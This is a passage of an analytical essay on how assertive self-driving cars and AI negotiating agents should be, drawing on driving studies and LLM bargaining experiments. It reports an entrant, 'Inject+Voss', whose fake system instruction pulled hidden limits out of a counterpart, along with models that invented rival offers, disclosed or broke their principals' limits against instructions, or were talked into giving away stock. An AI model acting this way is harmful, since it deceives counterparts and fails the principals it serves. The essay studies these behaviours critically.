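Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflict states, and the car in 43%. The experimenter started the car closer to the crossing point after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. This produced plenty of close encounters but also pushed the results towards an even split, so the figures don't show how assertive people are.

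How pedestrians yielded is more informative. Hardly anyone had given way four metres from the crossing point, but if the car kept going, nearly everyone had by the time they reached it. The increase in between closely matched the model's predictions. The fit was worse in the last metre, which few encounters reached. The model predicted that only about half of the pedestrians who had not yet yielded would do so there, but almost all of them did.

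The model fitted best when it treated a collision as being only as bad as a 3-second delay, which matches the earlier walking study but is very different from the virtual-reality result. Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be as bad as a delay of something like millions of seconds. The figure is probably low because the car moved too slowly to do much harm and everyone knew that the passenger could stop it. The model also records a collision whenever both parties are in the same square, so people may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass instead of an impact.

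The passenger made three emergency stops. The people involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safety measure. This is a small but direct example of what Millard-Ball predicted, because they pushed harder knowing that something would stop the vehicle. But all 27 participants knew about the passenger, and at most three pushed that far.

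The experiment shows that the controller works in real time on a physical vehicle, and that people's yielding roughly follows the model when they can only walk slowly in a straight line. It didn't test a car that always yields, so it doesn't show that Sequential Chicken gets a vehicle through a crowd faster than always yielding would. The car was also programmed with a collision penalty of 100 seconds, while people behaved as though it was 3 seconds, so the two sides weren't playing the same equilibrium.

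### Replacing the threat of collision

Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a car to cause an occasional crash, even though this follows from their own model. They add that if such a car killed someone, a court might see the programming as premeditation, which could make the death murder instead of manslaughter.

Even a tiny risk of not stopping adds up across a fleet. Suppose a fleet has 10 million contested crossings a year and doesn't stop in one in a million of them. If the threat deters no one, the fleet hits about ten people a year. If it deters most people, those still hit are likely to be the ones who never understood the threat, such as children and visitors. Even if human drivers already impose a larger risk through carelessness, they are supposed to reduce it, whereas the designer would be maintaining this risk to frighten people.

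The model works with any penalty that people want to avoid, so a car could replace a rare disaster with a small, frequent annoyance. Camara and Fox mention horns and jets of water, but the option they have studied most is intruding on personal space. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into an intimate zone (up to 0.45 metres), a personal zone (up to 1.2 metres) and a social zone (up to 3.6 metres). If a pedestrian pushes in front of a car, the car could make her uncomfortable by coming close without touching her.

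A milder penalty has to be much more frequent. If the discomfort of being crowded by the car is as bad for a pedestrian as losing 20 seconds, and pushing in saves her 10, the car has to crowd her more than half the time to deter her. If the discomfort is less bad than losing 10 seconds, even crowding her every time won't be enough. Some of the people the car crowded would have the right of way or just be slow to cross. Camara and Fox say that the legal status of deliberately imposing even small harms on the public is unclear. They compare it to a widely condemned experiment in which Facebook showed some users sad news without their consent.

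The car also gives up some of its safety margin. Camara and Fox define a trust zone, in which a pedestrian can no longer get out of the way in time but the car can still stop. The car's stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and a friction of 0.7, this is 4.3 metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second needs 1.3 seconds to cross the path of a car 1.8 metres wide, and the car covers 6.4 metres in that time. Between 4.3 and 6.4 metres, her safety depends entirely on the car braking.

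With the same reaction time and friction, a car can stop within 1.2 metres only if it is travelling below about 7 kilometres an hour. At higher speeds, a car that drove at someone until it entered her personal zone would hit her. This deterrent may therefore suit delivery robots on a pavement, but would be reckless for a car at normal street speeds. The low collision cost in the Lincoln experiment is consistent with people disliking close passes, but the experiment didn't separate this dislike from their wish to avoid being hit.

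### People also learn to handle assertive agents

People can also adapt to cars that pressure them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a car that used the leader-follower method and treated every meeting as a separate game. The car was rewarded for slowing the human driver down and avoiding collisions. Each participant met it 12 times each on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout. In the online version, 45 people watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another 10 people drove in a simulator. They first practised until they reliably got expert scores, so that later gains were unlikely to come from better driving.

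At the last meeting, online participants passed the car significantly more often than at the first, and the simulator drivers got significantly further along the road. Within 12 meetings, people had learned to disregard or avoid the car's manoeuvres. In the online study, the change was not significant at the roundabout because people rarely yielded there to begin with.

The planner went wrong because it used a fixed model of the driver. It predicted that she would brake whenever it merged, even after she had started speeding up to block it. Sagheb and colleagues describe the driver with two hidden quantities that change over time:

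- z is her current strategy, such as driving defensively.
- φ is the set of rules by which she changes strategy, such as slowing down after a car merges in front of her.

At each step, the model updates them as

z′ = g(s, a, z, φ)

φ′ = h(s, a, φ)

where s is the physical situation and a is what both parties just did. Standard methods leave out the second equation and treat φ as constant. With both equations, the robot can work out that cutting in today may get it ahead now but make the driver more aggressive next week. Like the probing planners, it keeps a belief about the hidden quantities and updates it as it goes.

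### Two tests of the adaptive planner

Solving the full problem takes a lot of computation, so Sagheb and colleagues first tested a simplified version on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone crossed their path. Each person met a standard leader-follower drone 25 times and the simplified adaptive drone 25 times. If a person insisted on going first, the drone had to back up.

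The adaptive drone had the usual reward for moving quickly and safely, plus

λ × H(person's belief about the drone's aims)

where H is entropy. Sadigh and colleagues had rewarded a car for reducing its own uncertainty, but this drone gained from increasing the person's. In practice, it switched at random between yielding only when the person was very close and yielding when she was still some way off.

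The adaptive drone spent significantly less time backing up than the standard one. But a drone that sometimes yields later may back up less even if people behave the same way, so this difference doesn't reliably measure the drone's influence on people. The standard drone backed up more in its last eight meetings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the adaptive drone yielded less often, but weaker evidence that this was because it prevented people from learning to expect it to yield.

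The driving study is more convincing. Twenty people drove alongside a simulated driverless car, each completing 30 motorway trials and 30 junction trials with each of three planners. One planner was the standard leader-follower method, another added random noise to that method's movements, and the third used the full adaptive model. All three influenced people at first. By the end, people had found ways to avoid the influence of the standard and noisy planners, but the adaptive car was still slowing them down on the motorway and crossing ahead of them at the junction. At the junction it also had fewer collisions than either of the others, though on the motorway it had about as many as the noisy planner.

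Participants found the adaptive car harder to predict than the other two, and felt they had to change their own driving more. The noisy planner's failure suggests that random movement isn't enough for a car to keep its influence, because a driver can ignore a slight wobble in the steering if she can still tell that the car is about to merge. The car had to stay unpredictable about the decision that mattered to her.

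### What unpredictability costs

Suppose that, in the junction game from earlier, the agent goes or waits at random, with equal probability, and the other driver knows this. If she went, she would face a 50% chance of a collision, which is far too high for her, so she always waits. When the agent goes, it loses nothing and she loses 5 seconds. When it waits, both lose 8. On average, the agent loses 4 seconds and she loses 6.5. If the agent always yielded and she always went, it would lose 5 seconds and she would lose none. Choosing at random therefore saves the agent 1 second but more than doubles the total delay, from 5 seconds to 10.5.

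In the driving study, the adaptive car was also rewarded when the human slowed down, so participants who felt they had to change their driving may just have been slowed by the car.

Unpredictability may also damage trust. Sagheb and colleagues asked people how predictable the car was, but not whether they trusted it or wanted to share a road with it. People usually want a driver's intent to be clear. If they can't tell when an agent will yield, they have to either assume each time that it won't, or guess and sometimes be wrong. The lower collision rate at the simulated junction shows that unpredictability need not make crashes more common, but those drivers risked only points and had met the same car dozens of times.

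An agent such as a self-driving car could limit the danger by being unpredictable about who goes first while always braking in time to avoid a collision. But people may learn this too. Once a pedestrian knows that the car will brake at the last moment, she can ignore its earlier show of assertiveness, unless the close approach itself deters her. A designer can't fully guarantee people's safety, let them know about the guarantee, and still rely on their fear of being hit to make them wait.

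### Deterring bullies

Another approach is to punish people who take advantage of the car. Sagheb and colleagues cite 2019 work by Cooper and colleagues on "bully-proofing" autonomous vehicles, which found that robots quickly lose their influence in a simple repeated driving task. Punishment is a general remedy in game theory when the same parties meet repeatedly, because it ensures that a gain now leads to a larger loss later.

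Suppose that an agent and another driver normally take turns at a junction, and the driver saves 5 seconds by pushing in on the agent's turn. If the agent then refuses to yield on the driver's next turn, the driver loses the 5 seconds gained. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will meet again and the agent will recognise the driver, the expected loss is half a second. The agent would have to refuse to yield on more than ten of the driver's turns before pushing in lost the driver time on average. Each time, it would have to go when the driver expects it to yield, which could cause the collision it is trying to avoid.

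Sharing records across a fleet could make it easier to recognise people who had taken advantage of its cars. Camara and Fox point out that modelling individual pedestrians would raise data-protection problems, and predicting behaviour from age or gender could conflict with equality law. They mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers. Leaving punishment to the police and courts is slower, but it doesn't require the car to do anything dangerous. It also gives the accused person a way to dispute the charge, which they wouldn't have if the car punished them.

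### When every car has the same policy

Human drivers differ, so a pedestrian who learns that one is timid has learned little about the next. But if every car in a fleet uses the same software, what she learns from one applies to all of them. In Sagheb and colleagues' first study, it took people 12 encounters to learn to work around the standard planner. Someone who meets three of the fleet's cars a day would reach that number in four days. Learning could be slower on real streets, where encounters are more varied and further apart, but people can also learn by watching others or hearing about their experiences.

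Sagheb and colleagues tested one robot with one person at a time, and leave open how their method would work with several people. Their planner tracks each person's habits, but a car in traffic usually can't do this because it won't know whom it is meeting. A fleet could instead estimate how people in a neighbourhood respond on average and how this changes over months. It would then have to consider how each decision affects later meetings, including those of its other cars. Yielding may delay a car by only 5 seconds today, but if it encourages more people to push in, it will delay other cars in the fleet later.

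The same habits make it dangerous to change the policy. If a fleet yields to everyone for a year and a software update then makes it more assertive, pedestrians will still step out in front of its cars, expecting them to stop. Until pedestrians learn the new policy, the cars need to be ready to brake as often as before.

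## Negotiating with a counterpart who may be bluffing

A buyer who says she can pay at most 6 may be telling the truth, or she may be willing to pay 10. The seller faces interactive uncertainty, as a driver does at a junction. But negotiators can talk, so they can also lie. Either side can also leave and deal with someone else. If they fail to agree, they lose only a deal or some time, so a negotiator can risk a standoff far more often than a driver can risk a crash.

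An AI agent also usually negotiates for someone else, called its principal. The principal gets whatever terms the agent accepts, including any the agent should have refused.

A party's reservation value is the worst price it would accept, which is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would take. A concession is a move from a party's last offer towards what the other side wants. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal. If the buyer's reservation value is above the seller's, some price would suit both, and an impasse loses them the difference between the two values. If the buyer's value is below the seller's, an impasse is the right result.

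### Pricing against a hidden limit

Suppose a seller has an item that costs nothing to supply. There is a 70% chance that the buyer values it at 10 and a 30% chance that she values it at 6, and only she knows which. At a price of 6, the item always sells, so the seller earns 6. At a firm price of 10, it sells 70% of the time, so the seller earns 7 on average but loses the other 30% of deals, which would have benefited both sides.

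Asking the buyer what she can afford doesn't help, because she would say 6 in either case.

If buyers who value the item at 10 accept that price, a refusal tells the seller that this buyer values it at 6. The seller will then want to cut the price to 6. But a buyer who expects the cut has a reason to refuse 10 even if the item is worth 10 to her. Suppose that both sides value a deal in the next round at 10% less than the same deal now. By waiting, she gains 10 − 6 = 4, which is worth 3.6 today. She will accept a first price p only if

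10 − p ≥ 0.9 × (10 − 6)

so the most the seller can ask is 6.4. A buyer who values the item at 10 then buys at once, and one who values it at 6 buys a round later. The seller earns

0.7 × 6.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 6 = 6.1

| Seller's plan | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at 6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Hold firm at 10 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Ask 6.4, then 6 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 8.6 |

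The seller does best by holding firm at 10, but needs a commitment that the buyer believes. A principal could set a minimum price that the agent can't change, but this works only if buyers know about it and don't expect the principal to step in.

The limit of 6.4 assumes that the buyer expects a cut whatever the first price is, but she needs a reason to expect one. If every buyer refused a first price of 10, the seller would learn nothing from the refusal and, in a final round, would do better to ask 10 again. An agent that always offers a discount after a refusal gives its regular customers a reason to expect one, much as people in La Rochelle learned from the minibuses that they could step out.

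The buyer's patience also matters. If she lost half the value of a deal by waiting a round, instead of a tenth, she would pay up to 8 now. A seller who still lost only a tenth by waiting would earn 7.2 on average, more than with a firm price of 10, and every deal would close.

### What bargaining theory adds

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard analysis of alternating offers in 1982. Two parties divide a sum of money and take turns to propose a split until one accepts. Each knows how much the other loses by waiting. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the fractions of a deal's value that they keep after a delay of one round. Whoever proposes should offer the other side exactly what it would get by refusing and making the next proposal. If x is the share that party 1 keeps when proposing, and y is the share that party 2 keeps when proposing, then

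1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

which gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both parties keep 90% of the value after each round without agreement, the one that proposes first gets 53%. If the other party keeps only 40%, the first proposer gets 94%. Rubinstein proved that each of these splits comes from the only equilibrium in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. The parties agree in the first round, so the more patient party benefits from being able to wait even though no delay occurs.

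When a negotiator's limits are hidden, delay can be evidence of them. In the pricing example, the buyer who values the item at 6 proves it by waiting a round. A buyer who values it at 10 could bluff by waiting too, but at a first price of 6.4 the bluff isn't worth the delay.

Some worthwhile deals will fail however well both sides negotiate. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and come from continuous, overlapping ranges, so neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile. It also assumes that either party can refuse to trade and that no outsider subsidises them. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which every worthwhile trade takes place, because each side gains by misrepresenting how much it values the item.

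In the simplest case, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. It misses 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

The theorem doesn't apply to the firm seller in the pricing example, because everyone there knows that the seller's cost is below both of the buyer's possible values. A price of 6 would always produce a deal, and the seller loses 30% of deals by choosing a higher price. But where both sides have hidden values, an impasse doesn't prove that either negotiated badly.

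A negotiator can also do well even when many of its offers are rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built agents that calculated with explicit beliefs. The purpose-built agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, yet they gained the most. The language models made more conservative proposals. A test that counted only completed deals could have ranked the purpose-built agents last, which is one reason for benchmarks to use several separate measures, as the one in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does.

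### Good deals, reached late

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a supply contract. The seller makes goods for 30 each, and the buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller thinks each is equally likely. Over up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with an optional message. The instructions gave both agents all the other facts, including how much each would lose by waiting.

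In the main experiment, each model negotiated against a copy of itself, 2,160 times in all. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium they had calculated for the same game.

| | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible gains, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

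A deal was always worthwhile in this game, so the 1.1% of negotiations that ended in impasse wasted value. But the models lost far more by taking too long to reach contracts that were mostly good.

How much this matters depends on how much value a round of delay destroys in practice. In the experiment, each party kept 90%, 70% or 40% of a deal's value per round of delay, so waiting two extra rounds could destroy from 19% to 84% of it. If two programs exchange offers in seconds, the real loss would be close to zero. Liang and Xu call the discounted figure a stress test. That figure is more realistic for a firm where a manager has to approve every offer.

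Part of the delay came from sellers' opening offers. In equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the reply reveals the buyer's demand. The models instead opened at an average of 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two demand levels. This is a reasonable guess at demand, but it doesn't help the seller much in finding out the actual level.

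Liang and Xu also classified the reasoning that the buyers' models wrote on each turn, and found that high-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8%, compared with 1.3% for buyers whose demand really was low. Impatient buyers bluffed least, although in theory they should have bluffed most. So the models' reasoning seems to have reflected why a buyer might hide high demand, but not when hiding it would help.

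The three most capable models found better contracts, capturing 98.9% of the possible gains before accounting for delay, compared with 91.0% for the three weakest. But they also took longer (3.25 rounds versus 2.75), and after losses from delay, both groups captured about 65%.

The weakest models had a more serious problem. In 19.2% of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, although it had been instructed to refuse such contracts. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the figure was 36.2%. The three strongest models never did this in the main experiment. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is serving its principal well, because some of the agreements may lose the principal money.

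Patience affected how the buyer and seller split the gains, though less than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but buyers played by the models got 40%. When the seller was less patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but the models got 71%. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience, but their analysis explains only 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total.

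### Rigid openings and needless concessions

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people negotiate the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take as little as $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated against itself 100 times, and the human results came from an earlier study with the same house and limits.

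| Negotiators, talking freely | Median price |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

People typically split the $10,000 gain evenly. In the typical sale by GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini, the buyer got all of it, so the seller's principal gained nothing by selling the house. Sellers running on three of the models often revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, despite instructions not to. Few concessions lose a seller more money, because a buyer who knows that price has no reason to offer more.

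Shah and colleagues then varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed to trade. A seller with another good offer should hold out for more, but when given details of the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios. The models often had fixed starting positions and did not consistently protect their principal's interests.

In the basic version with free conversation, o4-mini also bluffed by inventing other offers in 7% of cases, and people did so in 3%. Such a bluff can win a concession from a counterpart who can't check it, but it can also make the counterpart give up on a deal that was available.

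Shah and colleagues found that a fluent model can conduct a plausible negotiation and still get almost nothing for its principal. They also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to support this. Liang and Xu tested a wider range of models and found clear improvements.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes simulated consumer markets in which agents' negotiating skill varied widely, and *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites overspending and unreasonable purchases among the results. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom talked an AI shop agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The journalists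 were testing what they could get away with, as some real customers will.

An even split can also be a needless concession if the parties have different priorities. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes the good it prefers, their combined value is 400, the maximum. If they split both goods evenly, it is 300.

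Two small Llama models from Meta captured 75% and 76% when they talked freely and reached a deal, which looks a lot like splitting everything roughly in half. When offers had to follow a fixed format, the figures ranged from 76% to 84%. The evidence is limited to two weak models and 30 trials per condition, but it shows how a deal can look fair and still leave both principals worse off than they need to be.

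### Warmth and dominance

The largest test of negotiating style is a competition run from MIT. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then paired every agent with every other. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports a total of more than 180,000 negotiations.

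Another language model scored how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. The analysis also measured dominance. The main results were:

- Warm agents reached significantly more deals in every kind of negotiation.
- In the rental and job negotiations, which covered several issues, warm agents also earned more overall.
- Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less of the value and dominant agents got more.

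Dominance therefore helps an agent only if it doesn't drive away too many counterparts. An agent that gets 6 out of 10 from each deal has to close more than 83% of them to beat one that always closes and gets 5. One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value despite its demands.

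A negotiator can be warm without giving in. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well for itself, and its counterparts thought well of it. In the pricing example, a seller could be friendly and still refuse to go below 10.

The results are correlations, because nobody assigned warmth at random. A person who writes warm instructions may also write more careful ones. The comparison among completed deals also slightly favors dominance, since it leaves out the negotiations that failed because of it. GPT-4o-mini accepted a losing contract in more than a third of Liang and Xu's negotiations, so stronger models may respond differently to charm and pressure. Liang and Xu found that removing conversation altogether reduced agreement only from 98.9% to 96.4% and did not eliminate the differences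 between providers in how the gains were split. Their agents had precise payoff formulas, though, which probably made conversation less important.

One agent in the competition, "Inject+Voss", tried to get hidden information from its counterpart by sending what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message said the sender wouldn't see the answers, but the agent read them and used them to bargain. It was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparts rated it near the bottom. A person would probably recognise the trick, but developers train language models to follow instructions, so protecting the principal's limit is partly a matter of computer security.

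Each encounter was a one-off, so a bad reputation hurt an agent only through the scores. Vaccaro and colleagues leave open whether warmth would help agents more or less if they met again and remembered their earlier encounters.

### Agents trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's language model, asked each person what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

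Anthropic also ran three other versions without carrying out the trades. In two of the four versions, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same items across versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

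People rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 means a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had each model negotiate for them once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Somebody who sells a bike for $38 rarely finds out that it could have sold for $65, so a principal's satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent is negotiating well.

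Asking for an aggressive agent made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. These results don't contradict those of the MIT competition, where everybody used the same model and many entrants had refined their instructions through repeated tests. Anthropic's participants gave their instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes.

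A short interview can also leave an agent knowing too little about what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to trade and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. The agent and its principal ranked pairs of books the same way 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly for this reason, not because the agents traded badly.

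An agent can be uncertain about both its principal's reservation value and the counterpart's. Suppose a buyer's agent believes an item is worth 6 to its principal when it is worth 10. If the agent holds out against the seller's price of 7 and the deal fails, the principal misses a gain of 3. The agent could avoid this by asking the principal before walking away.

### When both sides hold firm

Suppose two agents can share a gain of 10, and each can be firm or flexible. If both are flexible, they get 5 each. If only one is firm, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both are firm, they fail to agree and get nothing.

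This is a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both agents follow the same plan, each holds firm 40% of the time. They reach an impasse in 16% of negotiations, and each gets 4.2 on average. Both would do better if neither could hold firm.

The result changes if two firm agents eventually agree after a delay that loses a fifth of the gain, leaving each with 4. Firmness is then the best response whatever the other agent does, because it yields 7 rather than 5 against a flexible agent and 4 rather than 3 against a firm one. The smaller loss from a standoff removes the only reason to be flexible, so both agents hold firm and get 4 each instead of 5.

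Liang and Xu's stronger models fit this second case better, since they always reached a deal but took longer to do so. As seller, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer against the weaker GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, and its average profit was $931, compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. As buyer, GPT-5.2 got 52% of the gains against GPT-5-mini but only 38% against a copy of itself. Its advantage came from facing a weaker opponent, which it doesn't have when it negotiates with a copy.

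The extra delay was worthwhile only if the seller lost little of a deal's value with each round. If the seller kept 90% of the value per round, 0.43 extra rounds would reduce the profit by about 4%. If it kept only 40%, they would reduce the profit by about a third, and the firmer seller would end up with less than $680. This rough calculation from averages suggests that a stubborn agent is a poor choice for a principal who needs a deal quickly.

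Principals can also tell an agent to act more or less patient than they are themselves. Liang and Xu tested this with principals who lost 10% per round, against counterparts told to be equally patient. Telling the agent to be less patient than its principal, and so readier to settle, improved the principal's average result for five of the nine buyers' models but for none of the sellers' models.

The principal and the counterpart both lose from an impasse, but a higher price in a completed deal comes entirely out of the counterpart's gain. In the pricing example, raising the price from 6 to a firm 10 earns the seller 1 more on average and costs the buyer 2.8. The difference of 1.8 is the value lost when deals fail. An agent that looks only at its principal's earnings would count the higher price as a success.

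The risk to the principal is smallest when the counterpart has no good alternative to a deal. MIT researcher Jared Curhan says in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (Walsh) that a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if the other side is cold or disrespectful. The threat of an impasse restrains a firm agent in other negotiations, but it does little to protect such a party. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

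## How assertive an agent may be

A negotiating agent that gets a better price by holding out takes the difference from the other party, and a self-driving car that goes first makes someone else wait. Neither is wrong in itself, since someone has to go first and most prices favour one side. But the agent works for the person who gains, so the limits on its assertiveness can't depend on that person's interests alone.

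An agent is assertive if it is ready to take or hold a contested claim, such as going first or keeping its price, but still gives way when safety or the other party's right requires it. It is aggressive if it refuses to give way even then, and passive if it gives up every contested claim. A claim is contested if another party wants the same thing and might reasonably get it, so driving fast on an empty road isn't assertive.

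### Creeping, overtaking and bluffing

An agent can act safely and still fail to respect the other party's rights. Suppose a pedestrian is halfway over a crosswalk and a car starts creeping towards her. The car will brake if she slows down, so it won't hit her. The creeping is still aggressive, because she has the right to finish crossing and the car is using her fear of a collision to hurry her.

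A car that creeps into an empty crosswalk to see past a parked lorry is harder to judge. It isn't trying to hurry anyone, but a pedestrian who arrives at the kerb can't tell. The car can avoid pressuring pedestrians by waiting until nobody is about to cross before it moves, and by stopping again if someone appears.

Decisiveness means choosing early and making the choice easy to see. A car that brakes firmly well before a junction is decisive without being assertive, because it is clearly letting the other driver go first. If the car rolls slowly up to the junction instead, the other driver can't tell whether it is yielding or edging forward to make her yield.

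An agent can also break a rule without contesting anything. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) gives an example from Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so a person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will cross the line to go around it.

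If the opposite lane is empty, a car that uses it to pass the truck takes no one's right of way. If another car is coming, that car has the right to the lane, and forcing it to brake would be aggressive. Suppose passing the truck means driving 20 metres at 5 metres a second. That takes four seconds, in which an oncoming car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres. The agent therefore needs to see at least 76 metres of clear road before it pulls out, and more for a safe margin. If the truck blocks that view, pulling out is unsafe even though the two rules conflict.

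In a negotiation, an assertive agent can refuse to go below a price without explaining why. Inventing a rival offer is manipulation because it works by giving the counterpart a false belief about her situation. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival offer to raise the rent.

A false statement about one's own limit is closer to the boundary of what is acceptable. Under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, what a party says it would settle for is not ordinarily a statement of material fact, because negotiators expect such claims to be unreliable. A buyer who falsely says "I can't go above 6" misleads the seller, but about something the seller already has reason to doubt.

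### The Cornell driving study

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how drivers react to cars that differ in assertiveness. They recruited 56 licensed drivers in New York City, of whom 50 finished and six dropped out with motion sickness. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove through 12 encounters with a driverless car, at junctions with no traffic lights and a yield sign on both roads. The car matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. It then followed one of three policies:

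- The adaptive car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. It kept slowing down until the network judged that it should cross.
- The never-yielding car drove straight through.
- The always-yielding car slowed down, rolled forward at a low, constant speed to the edge of the junction, and then drove through.

Participants met each policy in four layouts and rated their hesitation, relaxation and stress after every encounter. They noticed the other car in 544 of the 600 encounters, and the analysis covers only those. The table shows by how many points the average ratings for each of the other policies differed from those for the adaptive policy.

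| | Hesitation | Relaxation | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yielding car | 0.39 higher | 0.55 lower | 0.49 higher |
| Never-yielding car | No clear difference | 0.90 lower | 0.78 higher |

The always-yielding car caused the most hesitation, and the never-yielding car caused the most stress. After allowing for other factors, the car's policy explained 18% of the variation in relaxation and 15% of the variation in stress, but only 2.5% of the variation in hesitation.

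These results don't show that yielding makes people hesitate, because the always-yielding car never clearly yielded. One participant wasn't afraid of it but couldn't tell whether it would wait or slowly cross. Another called it "pushy aggressive", because some drivers inch forward like that to hurry others along. Yang and colleagues didn't test a car that stopped well short of the junction, which would have shown its intent much better and might have caused no more hesitation than the other two.

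Clear intent wasn't enough to make people comfortable. One participant said the never-yielding car's firmness made it easy to know what to do, but 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. People seem to want a car to make its decision obvious and to take account of what they are doing. The adaptive car did both, and participants said little about it except that it was fine or comfortable.

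The study can't separate the benefit of responding to people from the benefit of driving in a familiar way, because participants also rated the adaptive car as the most familiar. It measured feelings, not delays or near misses. The participants were mostly young drivers from one city, and they were in no danger. Each participant met each policy only four times, so the study can't show what happens once people learn to exploit a car that yields.

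### When drivers disagree about right of way

New York's driver's manual requires the driver on the left to yield when two drivers stop at right angles at the same time. When Yang and colleagues asked what mattered most in deciding whether to yield, 46 of the 50 participants mentioned who arrived first, and only four mentioned yielding to the right. Some of the others may have known the rule without thinking of it. But a majority believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whichever direction it comes from, which is correct when the cars face each other but not when they meet at right angles.

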